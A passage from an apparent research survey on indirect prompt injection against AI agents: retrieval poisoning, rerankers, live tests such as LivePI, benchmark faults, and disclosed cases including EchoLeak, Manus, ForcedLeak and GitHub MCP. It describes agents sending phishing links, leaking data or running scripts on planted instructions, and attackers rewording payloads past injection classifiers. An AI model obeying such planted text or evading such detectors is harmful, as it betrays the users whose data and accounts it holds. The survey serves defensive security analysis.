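An attacker who builds the prefix with the wrong embedding model may fail. A prefix built with the smallest Qwen3 model got its item into the top five only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Prefixes transferred well within the Qwen family. Those built with OpenAI's model also worked well with other models, averaging 74% and exceeding 60% on seven of the eight models.

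A company gets some protection from keeping its choice of model private, but how much depends on which model the attacker guesses. The protection is weaker where an attacker can easily plant many items, because one wrong guess then matters little. Money is hardly a barrier, since building a prefix cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question on the commercial services.

#### Knowing the question

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of the question. When the researchers reworded the questions, the share of planted items in the top five results fell by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and it recovered once they built prefixes for several wordings. The attacker must still guess the subject, and the researchers assumed that guess was correct.

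An attacker's guess about what users will ask is more likely to be right when more people search the same collection. Suppose 3% of employees ask about travel expenses in a given month. If the attacker emails text on that topic to one employee, only that employee's questions can retrieve it, and the chance that they ask about travel expenses that month is about 3%. If the text is in a knowledge base shared by 200 employees who ask independently, the chance that at least one of them asks is over 99%.

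### Email agents that rewrite the question

Chang and colleagues also tested whole agents on the Enron corpus, a large collection of real emails from the American energy company. They chose an employee with more than 50 sent and 50 received emails, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions that this person might often ask. They planted one email for each question. The agent could search the mailbox, send emails, look up contacts and run Python code.

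Agents often rewrote the user's question before searching, sometimes so much that it no longer looked like the original. This made the simpler method, in which the attacker copies the question, less reliable in one task, where the payload tried to spread itself and a phishing link through outgoing emails. The search returned the planted email only 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. The payload in that task had less in common with the question, so its ranking depended more on the text added before it. In the other tasks, the simpler method still worked every time. The optimised prefix got the email into the results at least 98% of the time in every task.

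The researchers compared these runs with an "ideal" case in which the agent always receives the payload. The table shows how often the attack achieved its aim in each case.

| Aim of the payload | Model | Retrieval assumed | Retrieved with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | GPT-4o | 77% | 66% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 64% |
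| Copy itself into an outgoing email | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 46% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | GPT-4o | 100% | 92% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 58% |
| Run a script that steals login keys | GPT-4o | 2% | 4% |
| Run a script that steals login keys | GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 26% |
| Same script, several agents working together | GPT-4o | 58% | 72% |
| Same script, several agents working together | GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 42% |

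Assuming retrieval sometimes overstated the attack's success and sometimes understated it. The same email can't succeed more often when it has to be found than when it is handed to the agent, but adding the prefix makes it a slightly different attack. The prefix changes the text that the model reads, and may change how the model treats the instructions after it.

Failed searches can't explain the drops in the table either, because the search almost always returned the email. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, since each figure comes from ten questions and five repetitions, and several vary widely between repetitions. The rise from 4% to 26% and the fall from 83% to 46% are the least likely to be due to chance.

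For the simpler method, failed searches explain most of the drop in the attack's success rate. GPT-4o put the phishing link in an email 77% of the time when it always had the payload, and the search returned the payload 56% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 43%, close to the 38% that the researchers observed. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 55%, and they observed 51%. At least in this task, multiplying the chance that the search returns the payload by the chance that the model follows it predicts the success rate fairly well.

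GPT-4o rarely ran the script when it worked alone, but often did when several agents shared the job. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code trusted a teammate's request because it never saw the email or the user's question.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are old models, so their obedience rates are weak evidence about current agents. The retrieval rates should stay relevant for longer because they depend mainly on the embedding model. A bigger weakness is that the researchers wrote the ten questions from the employee's own mail and gave them to the attacker. A real stranger would have to guess what the employee asks about, which might be possible for a widely shared subject, such as how to confirm a deal with a broker, but not for a private one.

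### Keyword search, hybrid search and reranking

Chang and colleagues tested only similarity search, and acknowledge that two common additions, hybrid search and reranking, might weaken their attack. Hybrid search combines the similarity score with a keyword score, which is higher for documents that contain words from the question. Reranking sorts the first results again with a slower, more accurate model. Two other studies from this year tested these additions, but not against the same attack.

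#### Pages built to rank in keyword and hybrid search

Zhou and colleagues planted pages in a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts and counted how often each page reached the top ten results. They built each page for a known question, using one of four methods. One method, for example, was to copy most of a relevant abstract and add the payload. They also tested a filter that withholds a page if it seems both designed to rank highly and likely to contain instructions.

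| Search method | Reached the top ten | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword method | 94.1% | 15.8% |
| Latent semantic analysis, an older way of turning texts into vectors | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| Hybrid of the two | 91.6% | 15.1% |

Hybrid search gave almost no protection, because a page on the right subject with the right words scores well on both measures. Hybrid search alone therefore probably wouldn't stop a planted item when the attacker knows the question. But the researchers didn't test a modern embedding model, and a prefix that scores well with one might contain few of the question's words and so get a low keyword score.

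The filter withheld about 0.6% of legitimate results. The researchers fixed all the pages in advance, so the filter's success rate would probably be lower against an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

In a smaller follow-up, Zhou and colleagues gave two small models 104 of the pages, all of which had reached the top five without the filter, and asked them to check a scientific claim. The researchers couldn't confirm a single case in which a model carried out the planted instruction. A high retrieval rate alone therefore doesn't show that an attack succeeded.

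#### A reranker can help the attacker

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on a shopping assistant. A search picks ten products, a language model reranks them, and the assistant sees the top five and recommends three. The attacker edits the description of one product to get it recommended, as a marketplace seller could.

The researchers tested seven kinds of added text in two situations. In one, they assumed that the search still returned the edited product. In the other, they reran the search after the edit. The table gives averages over keyword and similarity search for products that originally ranked tenth.

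| Added text | Still in the search's top ten | Success, retrieval assumed | Success, search run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed command | 59.3% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-Review, written by a language model | 92.3% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-Reason, written by a language model | 94.8% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP, written by a language model | 88.3% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Three kinds of optimised character strings, average | 74.9% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

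The fixed command made the description less relevant to the shopper's query, so about 40% of the edited products dropped out of the search results before any model read the command. CORE-Reason did slightly better once the search ran again, because its text stayed close to the query and the product moved up in the results. Benchmarks that skip retrieval may therefore overstate most attacks and rank them in the wrong order.

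When Yin and colleagues added the reranker without running the search again, the average success rate rose by 16.5 percentage points. Passing only the best five products to the assistant then lowered it by 4.6 points. A language model that reranks products has to read their descriptions, so planted text can influence it too. A developer who adds such a reranker as a defence may therefore give the attacker a second model to manipulate. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Qian and others that text inside a document led a language model to rank that document higher.

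Yin and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, as both reranker and assistant, partly because it was known to be easy to attack. A stronger reranker might rank the same products lower.

The fixed command's result was 59.3%, compared with the zero that Chang and colleagues found for bare payloads, because the seller's product already ranked among the ten best matches and the command only had to avoid ruining that. The stranger's bare payload had nothing in common with the question. Similarity search therefore mainly keeps out people with nothing relevant to offer, and is much less effective against a seller, a supplier or someone who writes a useful page.

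### A contest that scored retrieval separately

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran an email contest that scored retrieval separately from detection and obedience. Two of its four levels tested retrieval. In those levels, the simulated user asked about a named project or a quarterly budget, and the search returned the ten most relevant emails.

Roughly 9,000 of the contest's emails failed to reach the model. All of them were sent to the two search levels, since the other two levels always showed the model the attacker's email. If the search levels received between a quarter and a half of all the emails, between 5% and 10% of the emails sent to them failed to reach the model.

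This failure rate is low, but the contestants knew the subject of the user's question and how the search worked. One of the top teams reported that a short mention of the project in the subject line was enough to get an email retrieved, even when the rest of the email was about something else.

The search doesn't seem to have made the contest much harder. Against a text classifier, successful teams failed an average of 46 times before first beating the level with a project search, and 49 times before beating the level where the assistant always read the ten newest emails. Against a language model acting as judge, they failed an average of 518 times on the search level and 225 on the other. The number of failures varied enormously between teams, and many teams reused on one level what they had learned on another, so the effect of retrieval can't be isolated from these averages. The results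 are still consistent with the other experiments, in which an attacker who knows the subject has little trouble getting text retrieved.

### Newest messages, named items and web rankings

Many agents don't use similarity search for every task. Whether a stranger's text gets read then depends on other things.

An assistant that reads the ten newest emails selects them by arrival time, regardless of topic. The bare command that never reached the top five in the BEIR tests would be read if it arrived at the right time. Suppose a user receives 60 emails a day, evenly spread. Each email stays among the ten newest for four hours, so an assistant that checks once a day has a one-in-six chance of reading an email sent at a random time. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's questions or the embedding model, only roughly when the assistant runs.

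If a developer asks a coding agent to fix a particular issue, the agent opens that issue and perhaps its comments. It is almost certain to read text planted there, but it will not read text in any other issue, however relevant. On a public project, the attacker can see which issues are open and comment on those the maintainers seem likely to work on next.

Getting a new page retrieved through web search is harder. A search engine compares the page with a vast number of others, and also uses signals that an author can't create just by writing the page, such as links from other sites. Attackers have manipulated search rankings in real campaigns, but that takes more work than sending an email. An attacker who can comment on a page that already ranks well avoids most of this work.

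| How the agent finds text | What gets planted text read | What the attacker has to know or control |
|---|---|---|
| Newest messages | Arriving shortly before the agent looks | Roughly when the agent runs |
| A named item | Being in that item | Which item the user will choose, and permission to write there |
| Similarity search | Resembling the question more than most legitimate items do | The subject of the question, and ideally the embedding model |
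| Web search | Ranking high for the agent's query | A page that ranks well, or permission to write on one |

The same agent may use several of these methods in one task. An assistant might search a mailbox for emails about a project, open the newest one, and follow a link in it to a website. A payload has to be retrieved at only one of these steps to enter the agent's context. EchoLeak, a disclosed attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used email, where an attacker can target more than one of these steps with the same message.

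### Search agents that write their own queries

A deep research agent takes an open question, searches the web many times, and writes a long report. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that such agents may run tens or hundreds of searches in one session and choose each query based on what they have already read.

This makes the result of any single query hard to predict, but it also gives a planted page more chances to appear. If each of 50 queries had an independent 2% chance of returning the page, the agent would see it at least once in 64% of sessions. Real queries in one session cover related subjects, so they tend to return the same pages, and a planted page may appear repeatedly or never, depending on its subject.

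Luo and colleagues distinguish between attackers who publish their own pages, those who can edit an existing page on someone else's site, and those who can insert entries into the search results. They usually assume that the first kind doesn't know the user's queries and can't control the ranking. The second kind gains a page that search engines already rank highly. In WARP, another group's attack that they summarise, the attacker changed about 13 words on one popular page that users can edit. Agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of research runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. Those rates are high for a change that may require only a free account, but the page was chosen because agents retrieve it often.

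Some experiments on search agents still give the attacker a lot of help. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), the search tool fetches ten real results from Google, adds ten planted records, ranks all twenty by similarity to the agent's query, and returns the top ten. The planted records compete with only ten real pages and don't need to rank in Google. An outsider would have to control part of the search results to get the same position.

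*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) assumes even more, since its attacker supplies the retrieval model. It is still useful for understanding repeated searches, where the query changes each round and the planted document's strongest competitors can change with it. The agent may also reject a planted document that looks irrelevant, or find better evidence in a later round. Counting how often the planted document appears in the results would miss both.

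A planted page can influence an agent's later searches as well as its final answer. Luo and colleagues tested pages that contained no instructions and only introduced an invented measure for comparing products. In 3,520 runs in a closed test environment, these pages made the attacker's product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, while ordinary prompt injection with the same budget had almost no effect. An agent that accepts the invented measure may then search for it by name. Hardly any legitimate page would mention it, so the attacker's other pages would face very little competition for that query.

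These results don't show how often a commercial research agent would find a stranger's page on the open web. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences for search and research agents, and none of the studies tested poisoned pages on a commercial product from the first search to the finished report.

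## Tests on running agents with real accounts

Most of the experiments so far used simulated mailboxes, shops and websites, where the experimenters placed the payload themselves. A few researchers have installed an agent on a real server, given it working accounts, and attacked it through the services behind those accounts. A real mail or chat service can block or change a message before it reaches the agent. The agent's actions also have effects that the researchers can check, such as an email that arrives in another mailbox.

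### LivePI

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. They installed it on a rented server and gave it a Gmail account, accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a browser, a command line, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They also created files for an invented user, including a bank statement and a wallet key, so that an attacker would have something to steal.

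The attacker had five goals for the agent: to email out wallet files, switch off the firewall and automatic updates, download and run a script, forward a summary of the inbox, and transfer cryptocurrency. Combining these with seven surfaces and twelve attack techniques gave 169 workable cases. An attack counted as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged this from the record of each run, and the researchers checked evidence such as outgoing mail, transaction records and firewall settings.

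| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack) | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on the agent's machine | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public Gist | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
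| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The totals depend heavily on which surfaces an attacker can reach. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, and 15 of those involved group chats. Without the group chats, its failure rate would be 1.9% and Gemini's would be 22.7%.

#### Group chats

The attacker belongs to the same group as the agent and posts a message that addresses the agent and tells it what to do. By default, OpenClaw lets any participant talk to the agent, so the message starts the agent working without anyone having to ask it to read the message.

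Since all five models carried out each of these attacks, the cause probably lies largely outside the models. Zhao and colleagues traced it to the software that assembles the model's input. It labels a group member's message the same way as a request from the agent's owner, but labels emails and web pages as tool results. The attack worked even from an account that OpenClaw hadn't approved for private messages. It is closer to direct prompt injection than the other cases, because the software presents the attacker's typed request as the user's.

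The 100% figure applies only to an attacker who is already in the group. Someone with permission to invite people has to let the attacker into a company's Slack, while an account may be enough to join a public Telegram group.

#### Email

The user asks the agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, and one of them carries the payload. A stranger would need only the address to send that email, so the email rates of 2% to 20% are LivePI's best evidence of what an outsider could do.

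The test setup still helps the attacker. The email has to be among the newest five when the agent checks the inbox. With 60 emails a day and one daily check, as in the earlier example, it has a one in twelve chance of being there, which would cut GPT-5.3-Codex's 20% to about 1.7%. The request to reply also encourages the agent to act on what it reads. And the researchers chose their ten prompt techniques from 77 templates after pilot runs, which an outsider could do only with a similar agent to test prompts on.

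Gmail's spam filter could have stopped some of the emails, but the success rates don't distinguish emails sent to the spam folder from emails the model ignored. Both would count as failures among the 50.

#### A file on the agent's own machine

The payload is in a to-do list stored on the server, and the user asks the agent to complete the items in order. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a file could arrive through a shared folder. An outsider would need permission to edit a folder that the server copies, or would need to persuade the user to save the file and then give it to the agent. Sharing a new document with the user wouldn't be enough, because the user tells the agent which file to use.

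This request also helps the attacker more than most would, because the user has told the agent to do what the list says. Results ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% for GLM-5.

GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 had identical rates on every other surface, so the whole difference between their totals, 27.8% and 16.6%, comes from this file. On these results, a company whose agent reads no files that outsiders can edit would have no reason to prefer Kimi K2.5.

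#### A public Gist

A Gist is a short text or piece of code that anyone with a free GitHub account can publish. In these cases, the Gist is a tutorial on installing the programming language Rust, with a payload added. The user gives the agent the Gist's address and asks it to follow the steps.

Publishing the page takes minutes, but the attacker then has to get a user to choose it over the official instructions and every other tutorial. The test assumes the user has already chosen it. Even so, only Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attack, in 10 of 50 cases, and the other four models never did.

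#### Code repositories

The attacker publishes harmful code disguised as a package of developer tools, and the code runs when the agent loads the package. This is a conventional attack on the software supply chain. The model only has to install or load the package, not follow a planted instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions in text could miss the attack.

The attacker needs a free account and some way to get the agent to fetch this package instead of an established one. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, since even four successes out of four are compatible with a true rate of about 50%.

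#### Attacks on the agent's setup

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can change the agent itself. *Your Agent, Their Asset* describes 12 attack scenarios on another live OpenClaw instance with four models. The average success rate rose from 24.6% at baseline to between 64% and 74% when the attack poisoned one part of the agent's setup, such as its capabilities. Protecting the agent's files blocked 97% of malicious changes but also prevented legitimate updates. An outsider can't edit those files directly, so the higher rates apply only if the outsider can get the user or the agent to make the change.

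Zhao and colleagues also tried a defence that screens the model's input and checks each tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence blocked every attack or sent it to a person for approval. On ordinary tasks, it interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls. But the researchers had written seven of its rules for the resources in this setup, so its success here is weak evidence that it would stop attacks with other goals.

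### DeepSeek Harness

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, tested an open-source agent framework from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They used A.I.G, testing software made by their own lab, Tencent Zhuque Lab. They ran the framework's real code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but replaced the tools that read outside content and those that take sensitive actions with local stand-ins. An email that the agent "sent" was only an entry in a log. The agent therefore had no live accounts, and no mail provider or chat service could interfere with delivery.

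The test combined 16 content channels, each as plain text and as a file in its usual format, with 35 attacker goals and 13 ways of presenting the payload, for a total of 14,560 runs. These results come from one of the two judges, which applied fixed rules to the record of each run.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent fully achieved the attacker's goal | 5.6% |
| The agent partly complied | 2.0% |
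| The agent explicitly refused | 68.4% |
| The payload reached the model but had no recorded effect | 21.6% |
| Remainder | About 2.3% |

Ying and colleagues also combine the last three rows as "Failure / not reached", at 92.4%. Here "not reached" means that the agent did not reach the attacker's goal, not that the payload never reached the model. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) explains the same 92.4% as runs with neither full nor partial compliance.

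Payloads that never arrived are most likely in the unlabelled remainder, so their share was probably around 2.3%. The true share could be lower, because the remainder may include other failures. It could also be higher, because the rules count any final answer that resembles a refusal as one, so an agent that said it couldn't open a file might count as refusing. The share is small because the testing software gave each payload to the tool that was supposed to read it, so 2.3% is not a good estimate of the chance that a real outsider's text goes unread.

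#### Results by channel

The table gives the full-success rates for eight of the channels, each based on 455 runs per format. The last column is a judgement about access, which the experiment didn't test.

| Channel | As text | As a file | Who could write there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email header | 3.3% | 3.3% | Anyone with the address |
| Calendar event | 7.7% | 4.2% | A stranger, if the calendar accepts the invitation |
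| Transaction record | 2.0% | 4.0% | Someone who sends a payment |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% | The page's owner |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% | Someone in the conversation |
| Configuration file | 4.6% | 2.4% | Someone who can change the project |
| Skill | 14.3% | 16.0% | The publisher of an add-on that the user has installed |
| Hidden Unicode characters | 0.0% | 25.5% | Anyone whose invisible characters survive |

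Among the channels that correspond to a place where an attacker can put text, attacks through skills succeeded most often, but the attacker has to get the user to install the skill. Attacks through email headers require much less access and succeeded far less often.

Attacks using hidden Unicode characters never succeeded when delivered as plain text but succeeded in about a quarter of runs when delivered as a file. Ying and colleagues conclude that replacing a real file with plain text can skip the processing that determines whether a payload reaches the model. The effect is confined to a few channels. The overall success rate was 6.2% for files and 5.1% for text, but excluding hidden Unicode, it was 4.9% for files and 5.4% for text.

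The type of goal mattered even more. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to output a particular string. The second judge, a language model, counted these as successful in 35.7% of runs. It counted goals that required an action, such as sending money, as successful in 2.5% of runs, which is the more useful figure for a company worried about what its agent might do. The three string goals account for more than half of the full successes this judge counted.

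### Payloads that the agent never reads

Most benchmarks can't report how many payloads went unread. Some, such as InjecAgent, give the payload directly to the model, so it can't go unread. Others let the agent choose what to open but score only its actions, so an agent that never opened the email gets the same score as one that read it and ignored the instruction. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to save everything the tools return and check whether it contains the payload.

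*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models in a simulated set of nine apps. On average, the agents read the injected text in only 56.0% of runs, even though most scenarios included an added sentence telling them to read the user's texts or emails. They followed the injection in 10.2% of all runs, but in 19.5% of the runs where they had read it. Reporting only the first figure would make the models look almost twice as resistant as they were. More capable agents also read more of the planted texts, so they may encounter attacks that weaker agents miss.

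The payload's position in a task can have the same effect. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks that each needed three tool calls and put the payload in the first, second or third result.

| Payload's position | Followed | Read but not followed | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second result | 4 | 3 | 13 |
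| Third result | 2 | 5 | 13 |

Attack success fell from 60% to 20% between the first and second positions, but only from 67% to 57% among payloads that the agent read. Most of the overall drop came from agents that finished before they reached the payload. The counts are small and the model is old, but a researcher who looked only at the overall rate could mistake an unread payload for a resisted one.

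A fault in the testing software can also keep payloads from reaching the agent. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one benchmark whose software inserted a payload only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. The software never delivered 39 of the 43 payloads but counted every run as an attack. The benchmark saved only overall percentages, so nobody could have noticed the fault from its results.

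Undelivered payloads should make a success rate too low, but this benchmark also had a fault that raised it. It counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs from corrected tests, and the rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2% when success also required the right tool arguments. One model with a previously reported rate of 62.8% scored zero in the corrected test, although it read the payload in 41 of 43 attacks.

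### The testers' control over both ends

Live tests can reveal faults that a simulation would leave out. If Zhao and colleagues had put the group messages into a simulated tool result, they would have missed the label that made those messages look like the owner's requests. Checking the firewall or the wallet also gives better evidence of harm than an agent's claim that it has finished the task.

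In LivePI, the same people controlled the attacker's accounts and the victim's. They could admit their own attacker to the group, put the file on the server, and write a user request that led the agent straight to the payload. A test mailbox probably also contains much less competing mail than one somebody has used for years. Researchers who look for flaws in commercial products often use their own accounts too, because attacking a stranger's agent could do real harm.

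Splitting the test between two teams could remove some of this help. One team would use an agent for its ordinary work for a month, with consent from everyone whose messages it handles. The other would attack it, starting with only an email address and gaining any further access itself. If the first team saved every message that arrived and everything the agent's tools returned, the researchers could count how many payloads the filters stopped, how many the agent never opened, and how many it read and ignored.

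## Disclosed attacks: what the attacker had to do first

Security researchers also look for injection flaws in commercial products, report them to the vendor, and usually publish after the vendor has had time to respond. In these cases the planted text is tested against the product's actual filters, search and permissions, not a simulation. Two of the six cases below began with an email, and the other four began with a web form, a calendar invitation, a public issue and a message in a company's chat.

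### Two emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Although only employees can question it, anyone can add text to the mail it searches by emailing an employee. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a single email could make Copilot leak data it had retrieved for the employee. They called the attack EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the attacker could write from any address and that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. The second claim is slightly too strong, since a company could have rejected all outside mail.

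The attack had to get past three Microsoft defenses: a classifier meant to keep injections from reaching the model, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that limited the sites from which an answer could load images. The classifier passed the email because it read like ordinary instructions to a colleague, and the researchers found gaps in the other two defenses.

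The case is much weaker evidence about spam filters. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the email arrives, because it contains only text and no malware. That is plausible, but it leaves open how often Microsoft would deliver such an email from an unfamiliar sender.

Getting Copilot to retrieve the email took more work. The researchers sent one long email that covered many workplace subjects, so that questions on different subjects could each match some part of it. Ravia says the more obvious approach, finding out what the target is likely to ask Copilot, gives a relatively poor retrieval rate because a short email resembles only a few questions. Copilot retrieved the long email for questions on various topics, even though the researchers didn't know how its search worked. Ravia doesn't give a percentage. A strict length limit would have made this harder, so being able to send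 a long email helped the attacker get the payload retrieved as well as fit it in.

The employee had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email, but didn't have to open the email or click anything, which is why Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" and independent of specific user behaviour. Reddy and Gujral explicitly assume a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. EchoLeak doesn't work against someone who never uses it.

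Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts, which would limit what Copilot retrieves. Neither change limits who can email an employee. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

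The other email attack targeted Manus, an agent that people can connect to their Gmail accounts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security company Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to a connected account. Manus flagged the first attempt to the user as malicious. The researchers then tried several ways of disguising the instructions, until one caused Manus to run the email's contents as code on a server. The code was a harmless test, but Manus gave a warning only after it had run. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

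Salt Labs controlled the receiving account, so its researchers could see every warning from Manus's detector. A stranger wouldn't see the warnings, but the victim would, so each failed email would make the victim more suspicious of the next. The detector might therefore have been more of an obstacle to a stranger than it was to Salt Labs. An attacker could avoid much of this problem by testing emails on their own Manus account first and sending only the version that worked.

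The victim must also have connected a mailbox to Manus and asked it to deal with the email. TechRadar quotes a survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 27% to their calendars. If those figures are representative, an attacker who emailed consumers at random would mostly reach people whose agents can't read the messages.

### A web form and a calendar invitation

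Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. The security company Noma found that a stranger without a Salesforce account could plant text for such an agent by filling in a company's public enquiry form. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). It affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Web-to-Lead is Salesforce's version of the enquiry forms described earlier.

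The form's length limit hardly restricted the attacker. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the Description field's limit as 42,000 characters, more than the 32,000 listed earlier for such forms.

An employee then had to ask the agent about the enquiry. This condition is much easier to meet than EchoLeak's, because answering enquiries is the sales team's job. The attacker didn't have to guess a subject or outrank other documents, because the employee's request pointed the agent to the record that held the payload.

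Salesforce tried to keep data from leaving the system by limiting the browser to a list of approved sites. But one domain on the list had expired, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, so whoever registered it could receive data. The attacker therefore had to register the domain as well as submit the form. Salesforce has since secured the domain and made its agents use a list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, but strangers can still fill in the form.

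In 2025, the researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used Google Calendar invitations in a similar way to attack Google's assistant Gemini. They needed the victim's email address and invitation settings, described earlier, that let the event appear on the victim's calendar. The victim then had to ask Gemini about upcoming events. In some demonstrations, the payload took effect only after the victim's next ordinary reply, when Gemini operated devices in the victim's home. Google responded with several defences, including better detection of injections and asking users to confirm sensitive actions.

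### A public issue and a chat channel

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an attacker with a free GitHub account could expose a developer's private code by posting an issue in the developer's public repository. The developer has connected an agent to that repository and a private one through GitHub's MCP server. When the developer asks the agent to look at the public repository's open issues, the agent reads the attacker's text, fetches private information, and publishes it in a public pull request.

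Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack with Claude 4 Opus and a set of demo repositories. The agent disclosed the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The main barrier was user approval, which Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, requests before each tool call by default. The developer would therefore have had several chances to stop the agent. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers agree that careful checking avoids the attack, but suspect that many users choose "always allow". How much protection approval gives in practice depends on how many users do this, and the researchers' suspicion doesn't establish that number.

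According to Invariant Labs, GitHub couldn't solve the problem by changing the server alone, because the server did what the agent asked with the permissions the user had granted. The researchers recommend giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, and letting it use only one per session. Either measure leaves the attacker's issue in place but keeps the private code out of the attacker's reach. Maintainers can now also restrict new issues to collaborators, an option GitHub announced a year after this disclosure.

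The Slack attack required more access. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how a member of a workspace could use Slack AI, which answers questions about a company's messages, to steal information from private channels they couldn't open. The attacker created a public channel with nobody else in it and posted the payload there. Slack AI searches every public channel, including those the user has never joined, so the victim didn't have to know the channel existed.

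The victim had to ask a question that matched the payload's subject, such as where to find a stored password for a service, and then click a link in the answer. Of the six attacks described here, only this one needed a click to get the data out. In the data theft demonstration, Slack AI didn't cite the attacker's message as a source, and the message didn't appear on the first page of search results, so a person searching for the same information would probably have missed it.

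SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* describes the attacker as an insider, which is fair if the company admits only its own staff. An outsider would first have to obtain an account, perhaps by persuading an employee to send an invitation. PromptArmor suggested that an outsider could instead plant text in a PDF and hope that an employee uploaded it, since Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded files. It considered this highly likely to work but hadn't tested it.

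Slack at first found the evidence insufficient and replied that searching public channels was intended behaviour. It announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published.

### The six cases compared

| Case | What the attacker needed | Barrier, and whether it held | What the user had to do | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An employee's email address | Injection classifier, link filter and image rule all failed | Ask Copilot about a subject the email covered | Microsoft removed certain links and images from outside content |
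| Manus | The address of a connected mailbox | Detector caught early attempts, but warned too late about the last | Connect Gmail and have Manus process the email | The code no longer runs |
| ForcedLeak | A company's public form and an expired domain | List of approved sites failed | Ask the agent about the enquiry | Salesforce secured the domain and enforced trusted addresses |
| Gemini | The victim's address | Calendar setting, if it excludes unknown senders | Ask about upcoming events | Google added detection and confirmations |
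| GitHub MCP | A free account | Approval of tool calls, if the user checks them | Ask the agent to look at open issues | Users can limit the agent's access |
| Slack AI | Membership of the workspace | Private-channel permissions didn't protect the data | Ask about a matching subject and click a link | Slack issued a patch |

In all six cases, the user had to ask the agent for something, so even a "zero-click" attack required the user to act. Some of these requests are much more likely than others. A salesperson will almost certainly ask about a new enquiry, while a Slack user may go months without looking for a particular password.

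The vendor changes whose details are known mostly restrict what the agent may read, load, reveal or do. None of them stops strangers from sending text through the same channel. That is probably the right choice for a mailbox or an enquiry form, but it means a researcher who finds another way to get data out may be able to use the same form or inbox again.

### How vulnerability scores record prerequisites

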